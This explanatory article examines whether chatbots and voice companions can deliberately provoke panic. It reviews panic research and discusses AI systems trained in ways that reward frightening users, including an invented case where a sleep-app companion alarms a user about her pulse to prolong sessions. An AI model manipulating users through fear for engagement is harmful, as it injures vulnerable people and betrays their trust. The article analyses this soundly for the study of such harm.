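# AI systems that deliberately provoke acute anxiety or panic in users

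## When does an AI system count as provoking panic?

AI systems that provoke panic are chatbots, voice companions and similar programs that bring on acute fear in their users. Sometimes a person directs the system to do this. In other cases, its training may have rewarded frightening behaviour, or a company may have built a product that has this effect. The subject draws on psychiatry, which has studied panic for decades, and on newer research into how software can manipulate people. Users have reported frightening exchanges with chatbots, but direct evidence that a chatbot has set off a panic attack is thin, so whether a system counts as provoking panic depends largely on how one defines "panic" and "provoking".

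### Panic attacks and their neighbours

A panic attack is an abrupt surge of intense fear, with strong bodily symptoms, that peaks within minutes. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, lists thirteen symptoms: a pounding heart, sweating, trembling, shortness of breath, a feeling of choking, chest pain, nausea, dizziness, chills or heat, tingling or numbness, a sense that oneself or the world is unreal, fear of losing control, and fear of dying. The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* reproduce the criteria, which require at least four of these symptoms. The glossary of CIPSRT, a Canadian institute that studies the mental health of public safety workers, calls an episode with fewer than four a "limited-symptom panic attack". Barnhill writes in *Panic Attacks and Panic Disorder* (2026), an entry in the Merck Manual for physicians, that the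 symptoms may last from a few minutes to an hour. They can be extremely unpleasant, but they are not medically dangerous.

Panic disorder means recurrent unexpected attacks, followed by at least a month of worry about having more or of changed behaviour, such as giving up exercise, so a single attack is not an illness. "Unexpected" here means that an attack has no apparent trigger. An attack that follows a chatbot's message has one, so a clinician would probably class it as expected, even if it surprised the person, and it would not by itself count towards panic disorder.

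Several other states resemble panic. Worry lasts for hours or weeks and has no sudden peak, as when somebody lies awake over a chatbot's forecast of job losses. Ordinary fright is harder to distinguish from panic because the body's alarm is the same. According to the textbook chapter *Panic Disorder*, the difference is in how the person interprets the alarm. Someone who has just escaped a real danger knows why their heart is racing and pays it little attention, whereas someone whose heart races for no visible reason may conclude that they are having a heart attack. Psychiatrists have disagreed about whether an attack with an understandable trigger is normal fear, and Psychiatric Times' *Why Panic Attacks Are Nearly Always Pathological* (2013) is a reply to colleagues who think it is. The disagreement matters little for judging an AI system, since the person has the same experience either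 way.

Long-term distress has no peak. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the practices that the EU's AI Act forbids give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent on it, a harm that can build up unnoticed. Delusion is a false belief held despite good evidence against it, and a deluded person may be quite calm. Someone having a panic attack may also believe something false, such as that their heart is failing, but that belief comes with the surge of fear and usually weakens as the fear passes.

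### How common panic is

*Cross-national Epidemiology of Panic Disorder and Panic Attacks* (de Jonge, Roest and colleagues, 2016) pooled face-to-face interviews with 142,949 adults in 25 countries, from surveys run between 2001 and 2012. It found that 13.2% of respondents had had a panic attack at some point in their lives and 1.7% met the criteria for panic disorder, so only about one in eight of those who had ever had an attack also had the disorder. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), a study of one man's use of ChatGPT over three years of panic attacks, cites both percentages.

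The share of people who had a panic attack in the past year varied widely, from 0.9% in Shenzhen to 10.7% in the United States. The interviews relied on memory, which de Jonge and colleagues think probably made the figures too low. Newer figures for Australia are higher. *The Descriptive Epidemiology of Panic Attacks and Panic Disorder in Australia 2020–22* (Sunderland, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 27% of Australians had had a panic attack in their lifetime, as had 47% of females aged 16 to 24. It puts the past-year figure at 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for Australia in the older survey, but only the newer survey included 16- and 17-year-olds.

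These rates matter for any claim that a chatbot caused a panic attack. In the pooled surveys, 1.6% of adults had had an attack in the past 30 days. If chatbot users resemble those adults, about 16,000 in every million will have an attack in a given month whatever the chatbot does, and a few of those attacks will happen during or just after a conversation. Researchers also struggle to record attacks as they occur. Pan and colleagues cite a study that monitored 43 patients around the clock, for a total of 1,960 hours, and recorded 13 attacks.

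### What the maker of a chatbot controls

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program first trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. In use, the model takes the conversation so far, and company instructions that the user normally does not see, and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the reply and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Before release, the company trains the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it towards outputs that earn a higher score, called the reward. The reward may reflect people's ratings, another model's judgement, or how long and how often people use the product. The maker can therefore change the training texts, the reward, the hidden instructions, the memory of earlier conversations and the filters that block some replies. It can also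 change everything around the text, including the voice, the notifications and the access to a user's heart-rate sensor. A result for one version may not hold for the next. Pan and colleagues note that ChatGPT's underlying models, memory features and safety behaviour all changed during the three years they covered.

### What "deliberately" can mean

In everyday speech, a deliberate act is one that somebody intended. For AI systems, "deliberate" covers three situations, which this section calls directed, rewarded and designed-in fear.

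The simplest case is directed fear, in which a person wants to frighten someone and uses an AI system as a tool to do it. They might write a chatbot's hidden instructions so that it frightens users, or generate threats to send to a former partner.

An AI system has been rewarded for causing fear if its training favoured behaviour that frightens users, even if nobody noticed. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a model may imitate manipulative passages in its training data, or drift towards manipulation because it brings in more approval, clicks or viewing time. In the paper's definition, a system has an incentive to affect something when a causal path runs from its actions to its reward through that thing. If frightened people send more messages, and the reward counts messages, such a path runs through the user's fear, though whether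 training would really take that path is an empirical question. A system with this incentive may still never find the rewarded behaviour if it has too little data or training. Carroll and colleagues therefore reserve the word "intent" for behaviour that can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective.

Under a test from Ward and colleagues, restated in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose one action over another. Suppose a chatbot gives an alarming reply when a plain one was available, and that the user would have been just as afraid either way. If the plain reply would then have served the chatbot's objective equally well, the chatbot chose the alarming reply to cause fear. If the alarming reply would still have scored higher, for example because raters like vivid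 prose, the fear was a by-product.

In the remaining case, fear is designed in, meaning that someone chose or kept a feature knowing it would frighten some users, even if they didn't want it to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) treats a chatbot's intention as its designer's, and extends the idea to harm the designer could have foreseen, as the law of negligence does. A frightening by-product of training also belongs in this category if the company learns of it and ships the product anyway.

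The distinctions matter because criminal law assigns more blame for the same harm when the intent is stronger. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies this scale to algorithms. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that the law treat the goals an AI is built to pursue as the counterpart of a corporate policy, so a reward designed to get around copyright would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. By the same reasoning, a reward for signs of distress would count heavily against the company that wrote it.

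None of the three cases requires the system to have feelings or malice. In a directed case, any malice belongs to the person directing the system. In a rewarded case, the test is how outputs change when the reward changes, which an experimenter can measure without settling whether the model has a mind. Carroll and colleagues state that their use of "intent" makes no claim about a system's mind or moral status and does not excuse its designers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI models, advises care with words like "deception" unless an experiment has shown that the model privately represents the truth while stating something else. The claim that "the model wanted to scare her" needs at least as much care. EU law does not depend on such a claim either. In the Commission's reading, the ban on manipulative techniques can apply to a system that learned them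 from its data or training feedback, even if no human intended it.

Causing panic by accident is different from provoking it deliberately. A model may misread a question about a headache and produce a single alarming paragraph on brain tumours, for no reason that anyone can trace to its reward or design. The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken suitable precautions where serious harm is likely. Accidents are still evidence of what researchers call efficacy, meaning how far an output changes what people feel, believe or do. If an accidental paragraph sends a reader into panic, a deliberate one could too. A single accident is weak evidence of propensity, which is how often a model produces such output. If such outputs become more frequent as training continues, they should no longer be called accidents.

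### Five questions for any case

In security engineering, a "threat model" describes who could cause a harm, how they could cause it, and what could prevent it. A threat model for panic consists of five questions.

1. Who or what drives the fear? It may be a person, a reward, a design decision, or more than one of these.
2. Through which channel does it reach the user? Text is the obvious one. Others are a synthetic voice, images, and readings of the user's own body, which may be genuine or false.
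3. Against whom? A harasser picks a victim. A product reaches everybody who uses it, and in practice the harm may fall on the few who are prone to panic.
4. With what result? A fright, a limited-symptom attack, a full attack and a month of dread are different outcomes. Repetition matters as well. De Jonge and colleagues found that people with recurrent attacks had twice the odds of later developing another mental disorder, while a single attack carried no clear increase. That is a correlation, and the attacks may only mark people who were already at risk. The Commission likewise considers brief, reversible harm less significant unless it happens often, so one panic attack might well fall outside the EU ban, which also requires that the technique distort a person's decisions.
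5. What would stop it? Carroll and colleagues suggest penalising a system for its influence on people, or training it as though its outputs had no effect on some parts of a user's state. Mood would be an obvious candidate. Plainer measures include filters, testing before release and an easy way out of the conversation.

In an invented case, Mara is 24 and had one panic attack a year ago. She uses a sleep app with a voice companion and a wristband that reads her pulse. The company trained the companion with a reward for longer sessions. One night the voice tells her that her pulse looks unusual and asks her to stay on the line. Her heart pounds, her chest hurts, she feels dizzy, and she becomes sure that she is dying. The fear peaks after five minutes, but she stays in the app for forty minutes. In the company's trials, remarks about pulse had lengthened sessions and frightened some testers,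 and the company released the feature anyway.

The fear in Mara's case was designed in, because the company knew from its trials that the companion could cause it, but it was not directed, because nobody told the companion to frighten her. It may also have been rewarded, but testing that would require training a second version without the reward for long sessions and checking whether the remarks became rarer. The channel was a voice combined with a body reading, and an investigator would want to check whether the reading was accurate. The feature goes to every user, though Mara's history may have made her more susceptible than most. She had four symptoms that peaked within minutes, which makes this a panic attack. The remark probably caused it, given the timing, but this is not certain, and comparing many users who heard such remarks with many who did not would give stronger evidence than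 her case alone. The company could have stopped it by changing the reward or dropping the remarks. Mara could have closed the app, although a person who thinks she is dying may not want to shut off the only voice in the room. If a loose strap had produced one odd reading and the trials had given no earlier warning, the same night would have been an accident.

### Fear that people ask for

People seek out fear in horror stories and frightening games, and some now ask chatbots to write or run them. The author of a horror story intends to frighten the reader, so intent cannot be what separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Consent is a better test. Carroll and colleagues use "covertness" for how far a person is unaware of the way a system is trying to change them, and they point out that nobody can consent to an influence they do not know about. Horror readers can consent because they know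 the story is meant to frighten them. Carroll and colleagues also mention that one definition of manipulation is broad enough to label a story that plays on emotions as harmful, which seems a good reason not to adopt it here.

People can be aware of a technique without consenting to it, as with an open threat. The Commission reads the EU ban as covering techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. A horror game is acceptable if the player chose it, knows roughly what is coming and can end it. It is no longer acceptable if it continues after the player has asked it to stop, or if it presents an invented danger as one that exists outside the game.

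Exposure therapy is harder to classify because it deliberately causes panic-like sensations. In interoceptive exposure, which Barnhill lists among the treatments for panic disorder, patients go through the physical symptoms of an attack, such as breathlessness and palpitations, so that those symptoms come to frighten them less. The patient has agreed to this, and a therapist supervises. An app that set off the same sensations in someone who had only asked for help with sleep would lack that consent, supervision and therapeutic aim.

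Truthful warnings can also frighten people, and designers who include them know this. Whether a feature counts as deliberately provoking panic therefore depends on what it does for the user, as well as on whether its designer knew it would cause fear. Barnhill advises that people with chest pain, shortness of breath, sweats and shakes should often have a medical examination, especially if no doctor has examined them for these symptoms before. A chatbot is right to send such a person to a doctor, even though its reply may make them more afraid for an hour.

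## How does a panic attack start, and who is prone to one?

Psychologists have two main explanations of how panic attacks start. According to the cognitive model, a person mistakes a harmless bodily sensation for a sign of disaster, and the resulting fear makes the sensation worse. According to the alarm theory, the body's fear response goes off when there is no danger, and later attacks are learned reactions to sensations like those of the first one. Both theories treat panic disorder as a fear of one's own bodily sensations, but they disagree about whether a frightening thought has to come first. This disagreement matters for AI systems because a chatbot can easily give users a frightening thought but cannot directly change their heartbeat.

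### The cognitive model

The psychologist David Clark set out the cognitive model in *A cognitive approach to panic* (1986). It describes a loop:

1. A person notices a sensation, such as palpitations, breathlessness or dizziness.
2. They take it to be much more dangerous than it is. Palpitations, for example, seem to be the start of a heart attack. This step is the catastrophic misinterpretation.
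3. The belief frightens them.
4. Fear arouses the body further, so the heart beats harder.
5. The sensations grow stronger and seem to confirm the belief, which takes the person back to the second step.

The first sensation often comes from anxiety, but the model predicts that any bodily arousal can start the loop. *Does physiological arousal lead to increased catastrophic misinterpretation?* gives exercise and caffeine as examples.

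Whether the loop keeps escalating depends on how strongly each round feeds the next. As a simple illustration, suppose that each round of fear adds a fixed fraction, *k*, of the arousal that the previous round added. If *k* is 0.5, a first jolt of size 1 grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no upper limit, and arousal climbs until something outside the loop stops it. The same flutter in the chest can therefore lead to panic in one person but not in another. In practice, the cycle lasts until the bodily arousal subsides or the person feels safe, according to *Panic Disorder and Agoraphobia* (Craske and Barlow, 2014).

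Ohst and Tuschen-Caffier (2018), in *Catastrophic misinterpretation of bodily sensations and external events in panic disorder*, distinguish misinterpretations from frightening thoughts. People with many kinds of anxiety have thoughts like "I will have a heart attack." Such a thought becomes part of an interpretation when the person treats something else as a sign of it, as in "My pounding heart means that I will have a heart attack." In Clark's model, the interpretation must come before the fear. People in the middle of an attack think they are dying, but this does not show that the interpretation came first.

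Another question for the model is why people who have survived many panic attacks still believe, during the next one, that they are about to have a heart attack. Salkovskis, Clark and Gelder give part of the answer in *Cognition-behaviour links in the persistence of panic*. Patients avoid or leave the places where they panic, and during an attack they do things that they think keep them safe. Someone who always sits down when their heart races can believe that sitting down saved their life. In 147 patients, particular fears went with particular precautions, as the model predicts.

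### The alarm theory

The psychologist David Barlow describes a first panic attack as a false alarm: the fight-or-flight response, which would help a person escape real danger, starts when there is none. The person then learns by conditioning, in which a harmless cue that came just before something frightening begins to cause fear by itself. In panic disorder, many of these cues are inside the body. After an attack that followed a slightly faster pulse, a similar rise in pulse brings on anxiety or another attack, even if the person doesn't think anything is wrong with their heart.

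Bouton, Mineka and Barlow gave a detailed version of this account in 2001. They distinguish panic, which deals with a trauma already under way, from anxiety, which prepares a person for the next one. Conditioning mostly produces anxiety, but anxiety makes another attack more likely, and this is how a person goes from a first attack to a disorder. The fear can also spread. *Overgeneralization of Conditioned Fear as a Pathogenic Marker of Panic Disorder* gives the example of someone who panics in one shopping mall and comes to fear all malls. Similarly, fear of the sensations of panic can spread to climbing stairs, which produces similar sensations.

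The theory best explains attacks that have no apparent trigger. According to *Interoceptive fear learning to mild breathlessness as a laboratory model*, about 40% of panic attacks are unexpected. Some happen during sleep. In surveys that Craske and Barlow cite, between 44% and 71% of people with panic disorder had woken in a panic at least once. It seems unlikely that a sleeping person could misinterpret anything, but Kyriakoulis and Kyrios (2023), in *Biological and cognitive theories explaining panic disorder*, reply that the brain still processes information selectively during sleep, so these attacks do not rule out a cognitive explanation.

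Conditioning to inner cues is well supported as a general mechanism, but its role in starting real panic attacks is less well supported. Craske and Barlow call it robust and cite a large experimental literature, including evidence that it can occur in patients under anaesthesia. Much of that literature, though, concerns cues that signal the onset of a drug. *Interoceptive fear learning to mild breathlessness as a laboratory model* calls the conditioning of fear to inner sensations "a poorly studied phenomenon", with only a few laboratory experiments behind it.

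### What each theory predicts about a frightening message

Neither Clark nor Barlow was writing about chatbots, but their theories have different implications for them.

If the cognitive model is right, a message is dangerous mainly because of the meaning it gives to a sensation. In the invented case of Mara, whose sleep app told her that her pulse looked unusual, the app supplied that meaning, which is the second step of the loop. A message about a burglary next door would frighten her too, but she would panic only if she then misread her pounding heart. Salkovskis and Clark, in *Panic disorder and hypochondriasis*, argue that panic differs from persistent health anxiety partly in how imminent the feared catastrophe seems, and partly in whether anxiety can quickly intensify the symptom. By this reasoning, a chatbot's claim that a mole may turn cancerous over several years should cause lasting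 worry more often than panic. A believable, harmless explanation of the sensation should weaken an attack, because it removes the misinterpretation.

The alarm theory implies that a message's content matters less and the user's history matters more. In someone who has had attacks before, any message that quickens the pulse could trigger another, even if it has nothing to do with the body and they don't believe it. An app that keeps such a person anxious for weeks would make an attack more likely, even if no single message caused it. If Mara had panicked while listening to the companion, its voice might later frighten her whatever it was saying, and many uneventful nights would help her more than a harmless explanation.

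The two accounts differ most clearly on the role of belief. If people who dismissed an alarming message panicked as often as people who accepted it, that would support the alarm theory. Someone investigating a real incident could ask the user what they thought and felt, and in what order. The answers would be weak evidence, though, because people reconstruct an attack from memory and may not notice a thought that lasts half a second.

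### How strong is the evidence for misinterpretation?

If misinterpretation drives panic, people with panic disorder should be more prone to it than anyone else. Ohst and Tuschen-Caffier tested this by pooling seven studies that included 174 patients with panic disorder in total. All seven used a version of the same questionnaire, which describes ambiguous situations, such as noticing that one's heart is pounding, and asks why each might be happening. People first answer in their own words, then rank three given explanations by how readily each would come to mind. Other items describe events outside the body, such as a smell of smoke. The researchers compared how strongly each group favoured explanations that involved harm.

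The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Positive numbers mean that patients with panic disorder chose harmful explanations more than the comparison group did.

| What the item described | Comparison group | Answers in own words | Ranked explanations |
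|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily sensations | Healthy people | 0.76 | 2.09 |
| Bodily sensations | Patients with other anxiety disorders | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| External events | Healthy people | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| External events | Patients with other anxiety disorders | −0.06 | −0.41 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.76 puts the average panic patient above about 78% of healthy people. Compared with other anxious patients, panic patients were no more inclined to interpret a smell of smoke as a sign of disaster, but they were more inclined to interpret a pounding heart that way. Clark's model predicts this pattern, which a general habit of fearing the worst would not produce.

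The largest numbers in the table are the least reliable. The ranked results leave out two studies that used a modified questionnaire, which replaced one of the harmless explanations with an anxiety-related one. Ohst and Tuschen-Caffier excluded them because this change could raise the comparison groups' scores. In those two studies, the difference for bodily sensations was −0.06 against healthy people and 0.29 against other anxious patients, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The own-words results include both studies, so 0.76 and 0.60 are the safer figures. Some of the original groups were also very small, with as few as nine patients.

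Ohst and Tuschen-Caffier think their results count against the view that catastrophic thoughts are a mere by-product of panic. That seems too strong, because the patients already had panic disorder when they answered, and repeated attacks may have taught them to read a racing heart as a sign of danger. They also answered outside an attack, when a tendency to misinterpret bodily sensations might be hard to detect. *Does physiological arousal lead to increased catastrophic misinterpretation?* describes an experiment meant to address this second problem by raising participants' physiological arousal first. The arousal did not significantly change the differences between the groups. The averages were in the expected direction, though, since panic patients on average misinterpreted more than other anxious patients after the arousal but not without it.

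A deeper objection is that no result could prove the model wrong. Roth, Wilhelm and Pettit (2005), in *Are Current Theories of Panic Falsifiable?*, examined six theories and judged this one the least falsifiable because thoughts are so elusive. If a patient reports an attack without any frightening thought, a defender of the model can say that the thought was automatic and too quick to notice. Craske and Barlow make the same complaint about "automatic appraisals". *The Weight of Cognitions in Panic* adds that nobody had directly tested whether catastrophic thoughts are necessary and sufficient for an attack. Its own experiment with pairs of words (a method discussed in the next section) found no support for a causal role.

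The alarm theory is open to a similar objection. A defender can explain any unexpected attack by a bodily change too slight for the person to notice, which is no easier to check than an unnoticed thought. Roth and colleagues also criticise a version with three kinds of alarm for not making clear which attacks belong to which kind. They do not recommend abandoning the theories, since all six have stimulated useful work and the untestable parts can be changed.

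The choice between the two theories may matter less for judging an AI system than it does to theorists. Craske and Barlow accept that catastrophic thoughts can become conditioned triggers, so such a thought may be enough to set off an attack without being necessary for one. On either theory, a message that prompts such a thought in a vulnerable person could plausibly contribute to an attack.

### Sensing the body and fearing it

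People who panic often seem to notice every flutter in their chest. They might be unusually good at sensing their bodies or unusually afraid of what they sense, and researchers measure these traits separately. Interoceptive accuracy is how well a person detects internal signals, such as heartbeats, and researchers test it by comparing what the person detects with a recording. Anxiety sensitivity is the fear of anxiety's bodily sensations, based on a belief that they are dangerous, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. A trained runner might detect every heartbeat without fear, and someone who rarely notices their heart might still be terrified whenever they do.

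In *The roles of interoceptive sensitivity and metacognitive interoception in panic*, Yoris, Esteves and colleagues (2015) measured both in the same people. They compared 21 patients with anxiety disorders, all of whom had had a panic attack in the past month, with 13 healthy people who had never had one. Participants first tapped a key in time with recorded heartbeats, which showed how well they could follow a rhythm. They then tapped in time with their own heartbeat while a machine recorded the real beats. They did this first without help, then while hearing their heartbeat, and then again without hearing it.

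The patients were no more accurate than the healthy group in any of these conditions, but they were much more afraid of bodily sensations. On a 17-item questionnaire about sensations such as palpitations and dizziness, patients scored 47 on average and healthy people 23, or about 2.8 and 1.4 per item on a five-point scale. A second questionnaire, on worries about the physical consequences of anxiety, gave a similar result.

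The result contradicted Yoris and colleagues' prediction that the patients would be more accurate. But the study was small and could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. The participants were also at rest, and earlier work suggests that people detect their heartbeats better when aroused. Some of the patients had other anxiety disorders, though the result held when the researchers looked only at those with panic disorder.

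Other heartbeat tasks have given mixed results, partly because they measure different things. *Interoception*, a critique of methods in the field, describes two main types. In one, people follow or count their heartbeats, and in the other they combine the feeling of the heartbeat with an outside signal. Yoris and colleagues note that counting taxes working memory, while the second type divides attention between the heart and the signal. They report that panic patients have performed better only on counting tasks, and not consistently. A pooled analysis cited in *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy* found that accurate heartbeat perception was more common in people with panic disorder than in healthy people, but no more common than in people with other anxiety disorders. *Exploring the role of interoception in anxious traits and symptoms* found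 no correlation between anxiety symptoms and performance on either type of task in a non-patient sample.

Craske and Barlow think that panic patients do detect bodily arousal better, and they attribute the contrary findings to problems of method. Yet some of their own evidence shows that patients can be wrong about what their bodies are doing. Patients are more likely than other people to report an irregular heartbeat when their heartbeat is regular. In a study by Margraf and colleagues, 40% of the panic attacks that people reported came without any rise in heart rate, though Craske and Barlow suspect that these episodes were anxious anticipation rather than true panic.

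Sensing one's heartbeat accurately may make some people slightly more vulnerable, but fear of bodily sensations (anxiety sensitivity) separates patients from healthy people far more clearly. A wristband can show people their pulse whether or not they can feel it, so being bad at sensing one's heart would give little protection against an alarming remark about it. A user with low anxiety sensitivity might dismiss the same remark.

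### What happens when researchers provoke panic

For decades, researchers have brought on panic-like states in the laboratory to study them. In these challenge tests, volunteers inhale air with added carbon dioxide or receive an infusion of sodium lactate, and report their symptoms and fear. Because the procedures change the body directly, researchers can compare how different people react to roughly the same disturbance.

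In several studies that Craske and Barlow cite, carbon dioxide frightened patients with panic disorder more than it frightened healthy volunteers or patients with other anxiety disorders. In a test with adrenaline, however, panic patients and people with social phobia reacted alike. When researchers tracked volunteers' anxiety before, during and after a carbon dioxide test, most stayed calm throughout. A smaller group had a sharp spike of anxiety during the test, and another was anxious from beginning to end.

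The share of people who have a full attack depends heavily on who takes part and what the researchers count as an attack. In two studies of people who were not selected as patients, Harrington and colleagues recorded an attack in 21% of participants and Coryell and colleagues in 64%. Both studies mixed healthy volunteers with people at higher risk, who had either high anxiety sensitivity or a relative with panic disorder, so neither figure is a rate for the general public.

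One biological explanation for the patients' stronger reactions comes from the psychiatrist Donald Klein. He proposed that the brain has a suffocation monitor, which treats a rise in carbon dioxide as a sign that air is running out, and that this monitor is too sensitive in people with panic disorder. As Kyriakoulis and Kyrios describe the theory, rapid breathing during an attack is a defence against imagined suffocation, not the cause of the attack. There is some evidence that the monitor's sensitivity can change. Lactate produced panic-like symptoms in healthy volunteers after a drug had blocked their bodies' own opioids.

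The setting also changes the response, so a disturbance of the body is only part of the explanation. According to *Panic Disorder*, patients report much less fear and panic during these tests when they think that the procedure is safe or that they can control it. The company of a person they trust has a similar effect, as does earlier therapy that reduced their fear of bodily sensations. These findings fit the cognitive model well, since the gas is the same and only the patients' interpretation of it has changed. But in another adrenaline study, giving patients more control and predictability did not change how often they panicked.

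Challenge tests show that panic can start in the body and that beliefs about safety can dampen it, but not that beliefs alone can start it. A chatbot cannot expose users to carbon dioxide, so the 64% reaction rate to the gas is not an estimate of how users would react to a chatbot's text.

### What treatment shows about fear of sensations

In interoceptive exposure, therapists bring on similar sensations as a treatment. Over repeated sessions, the patient learns that a pounding heart is unpleasant but that nothing terrible follows. *Interoceptive fear learning to mild breathlessness as a laboratory model* reports that the treatment significantly reduces long-term anxiety in people with panic disorder.

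Both theories can explain why. In Clark's theory, the patient has tested the belief that a racing heart means a heart attack and found it false. In the alarm theory, the cue has appeared many times without panic, so the learned fear has weakened. The success of exposure therefore doesn't favor either theory. Craske and Barlow cite studies in which patients perceived their heartbeat about as accurately after successful treatment as before it, which shows that fear of a sensation can change while the ability to detect it stays the same. This is perhaps the best reason to treat accuracy and anxiety sensitivity as separate traits.

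It is harder to say how much the exposure contributes, because therapists usually combine it with other methods. Full courses of cognitive-behavioural therapy, which also include education about panic and work on frightening beliefs, typically leave 70% to 80% of patients free of panic, according to *Panic Disorder*. The effect does not always last. In one follow-up, a third of those who were panic-free two years after therapy had had an attack during the preceding year. Studies that tried to separate the effects of the methods have given confusing results. When therapists added either interoceptive exposure or breathing training to work on beliefs, exposure did slightly better. In another study, patients with agoraphobia (a fear of situations from which escape would be difficult) practised being in feared places, and adding a package of breathing training and repeated exposure to the effects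 of fast breathing brought no further benefit. Work on beliefs can also succeed without exposure, which supports Clark's account.

Catastrophic thoughts may not drive panic disorder in every patient. In the Japanese study *Sensitization of catastrophic cognition in cognitive-behavioral therapy for panic disorder*, Noda, Nakano and colleagues (2007) followed 79 patients who completed a ten-week group course that included interoceptive exposure. In 52 of them, catastrophic thoughts declined, and their average score for the severity of panic disorder fell from 13.2 to 5.9. In 11 others, catastrophic thoughts became more frequent, yet their average severity score still fell a little, from 11.1 to 9.1. If such thoughts drove the disorder in everyone, those 11 should have become worse. That group was small, and the study had no untreated patients for comparison, so some of the improvement may have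 come with time. The much larger improvement in the other 52 suggests that a decline in catastrophic thoughts usually accompanies recovery.

Treatment also shows that the circumstances in which someone feels a sensation matter, as well as the sensation itself. Patients who carry a pill bottle or keep a trusted person close feel better for the moment, but may never learn that they would have been fine without that help. Reassurance seeking, discussed in a later section, can have the same effect. Exposure therapy is not evidence that frightening people makes them tougher, because patients in therapy stay with the sensation long enough to have a chance to learn that their fear is mistaken. Someone whom an app frightens at night may close it at the peak of fear, having learned only that their heart is dangerous. Bouton and colleagues' theory predicts that such an experience would add to the conditioning.

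### Who is at greater risk?

Sex and age are the simplest predictors of panic disorder. In a large American survey, 6.2% of women and 3.1% of men had had the disorder at some point in their lives, according to Kyriakoulis and Kyrios. It most often begins in the late teens or early adulthood and is rare before the age of 14. Many users of companion apps are young adults, so these products reach people at the age when panic disorder typically begins.

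Panic disorder also runs in families. Close relatives of patients are up to three times as likely to have it as other people, and twin studies estimate its heritability at 30% to 48%. Heritability is the share of variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences, so it does not give an individual's chance of developing the disorder. Researchers have not found a gene that reliably predicts panic disorder.

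Temperament partly predicts who will have panic attacks. In studies that followed adolescents over time, neuroticism, a tendency to react to stress with negative emotions, predicted first panic attacks. Anxiety sensitivity has also predicted attacks over one to four years in adolescents, college students and adults. It predicted who would have spontaneous attacks during five weeks of military basic training, even after researchers accounted for earlier attacks and general anxiety. Bouton and colleagues object that the relationship is fairly small, not specific to panic and weaker than the one with neuroticism. Cause also runs in both directions, since attacks raise anxiety sensitivity. A fright with no other lasting effect could therefore leave someone more afraid of the next one.

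Experience also contributes. In a long-running New Zealand study, childhood breathing problems and a parent's poor health predicted panic disorder at 18 or 21. People with the disorder also report more sexual and physical abuse in childhood, although these findings rely on adults' memories. *Panic Disorder* reports that about 72% of patients recall a stressful event around the time of their first attack, but people with other anxiety disorders report just as many such events before their own troubles began. Stress seems to matter more in people who already fear their bodily sensations. In a Russian sample, the combination of stress and this fear was associated with more attacks in the past week than general negative feeling could explain.

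Reactions to a carbon dioxide test predicted later panic attacks only modestly in three studies that followed people for between one and four years. Panic symptoms during the test had a correlation of about 0.41 with later attacks, so they accounted for roughly a sixth (0.41 squared) of the variation in who went on to panic. Most of the strength of that correlation came from a single study, and the other results were weaker. In Harrington and colleagues' study, only 33% of the people who later had an attack had panicked during the test, compared with 65% in Coryell and colleagues'. In the one study where some participants developed panic disorder, their reactions to the test had not predicted it.

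All of these studies concern attacks over months or years. Predicting that a particular person will panic on a particular evening is much harder, because attacks are rare. Suppose a trait doubled the monthly rate of 1.6% from the pooled international surveys. Of every 1,000 people with the trait, 32 would have an attack in a given month, and hardly any of those attacks would fall within a given ten-minute conversation. A company that tried to screen out vulnerable users would turn away many people who were in no danger and still miss some who were. But if a product feature doubled the monthly rate among a million users, 16,000 more people would have an attack each month, and no one could identify them in advance.

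## Can words, voices or body readings alone set off panic?

A chatbot can only supply information, such as a sentence, a tone of voice or a number it presents as the user's pulse. Psychologists have tried all of these on volunteers, mostly long before chatbots existed. In people with panic disorder, information alone has often raised anxiety and sometimes been followed by a full attack. In healthy people it has usually had a much weaker effect, although a small experiment with frightening talk is an exception.

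### Words on a screen

The most direct test used pairs of words that link a sensation to a disaster, such as "palpitations" and "heart attack". In 1988, Clark and colleagues reported that 83% of patients with panic disorder, about ten of the 12 tested, had an attack while reading a series of these pairs. The study also included 8 recovered patients and 12 healthy volunteers. Several books and papers cited the result, but in *The Weight of Cognitions in Panic*, Dutch and Belgian researchers reported that nobody had repeated it in a controlled experiment, and they tried to do so.

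To check which pairs were frightening, the researchers first showed them one at a time to 21 patients with panic disorder, 20 patients with other anxiety disorders and 30 healthy people, who rated their anxiety from 0 to 100 after each pair. The median rating for the panic-related pairs was 52 among panic patients, 19 among the other patients and below 2 among healthy people. The researchers dropped a pair about headaches and brain tumours because it did not frighten panic patients more than the others. This fits Salkovskis and Clark's argument that panic depends on how imminent the catastrophe seems, since a brain tumour is a less immediate danger than a heart attack.

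In the main experiment, a new set of 20 panic patients, 20 other anxious patients and 30 healthy people read the nine remaining pairs as one continuous series. Nobody had a panic attack, which the researchers, like Clark's team, defined as a sudden rise in anxiety to at least 50 points. Among panic patients, the median rise was 3.5 points for the panic-related words and 3 points for neutral words. The other anxious patients reacted about as strongly as the panic patients.

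This is good evidence against a rate anywhere near 83%, but weaker evidence against a low one. If one panic patient in ten would have an attack in this situation, a group of 20 would still have no attacks about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The results of the study's two stages also seem inconsistent, because pairs rated around 52 in the first stage barely changed anyone's ratings in the second. This is partly because the first figure is a level and the second is a change. But patients also had longer to think about each pair in the first stage, so the series in the second stage may have been less frightening.

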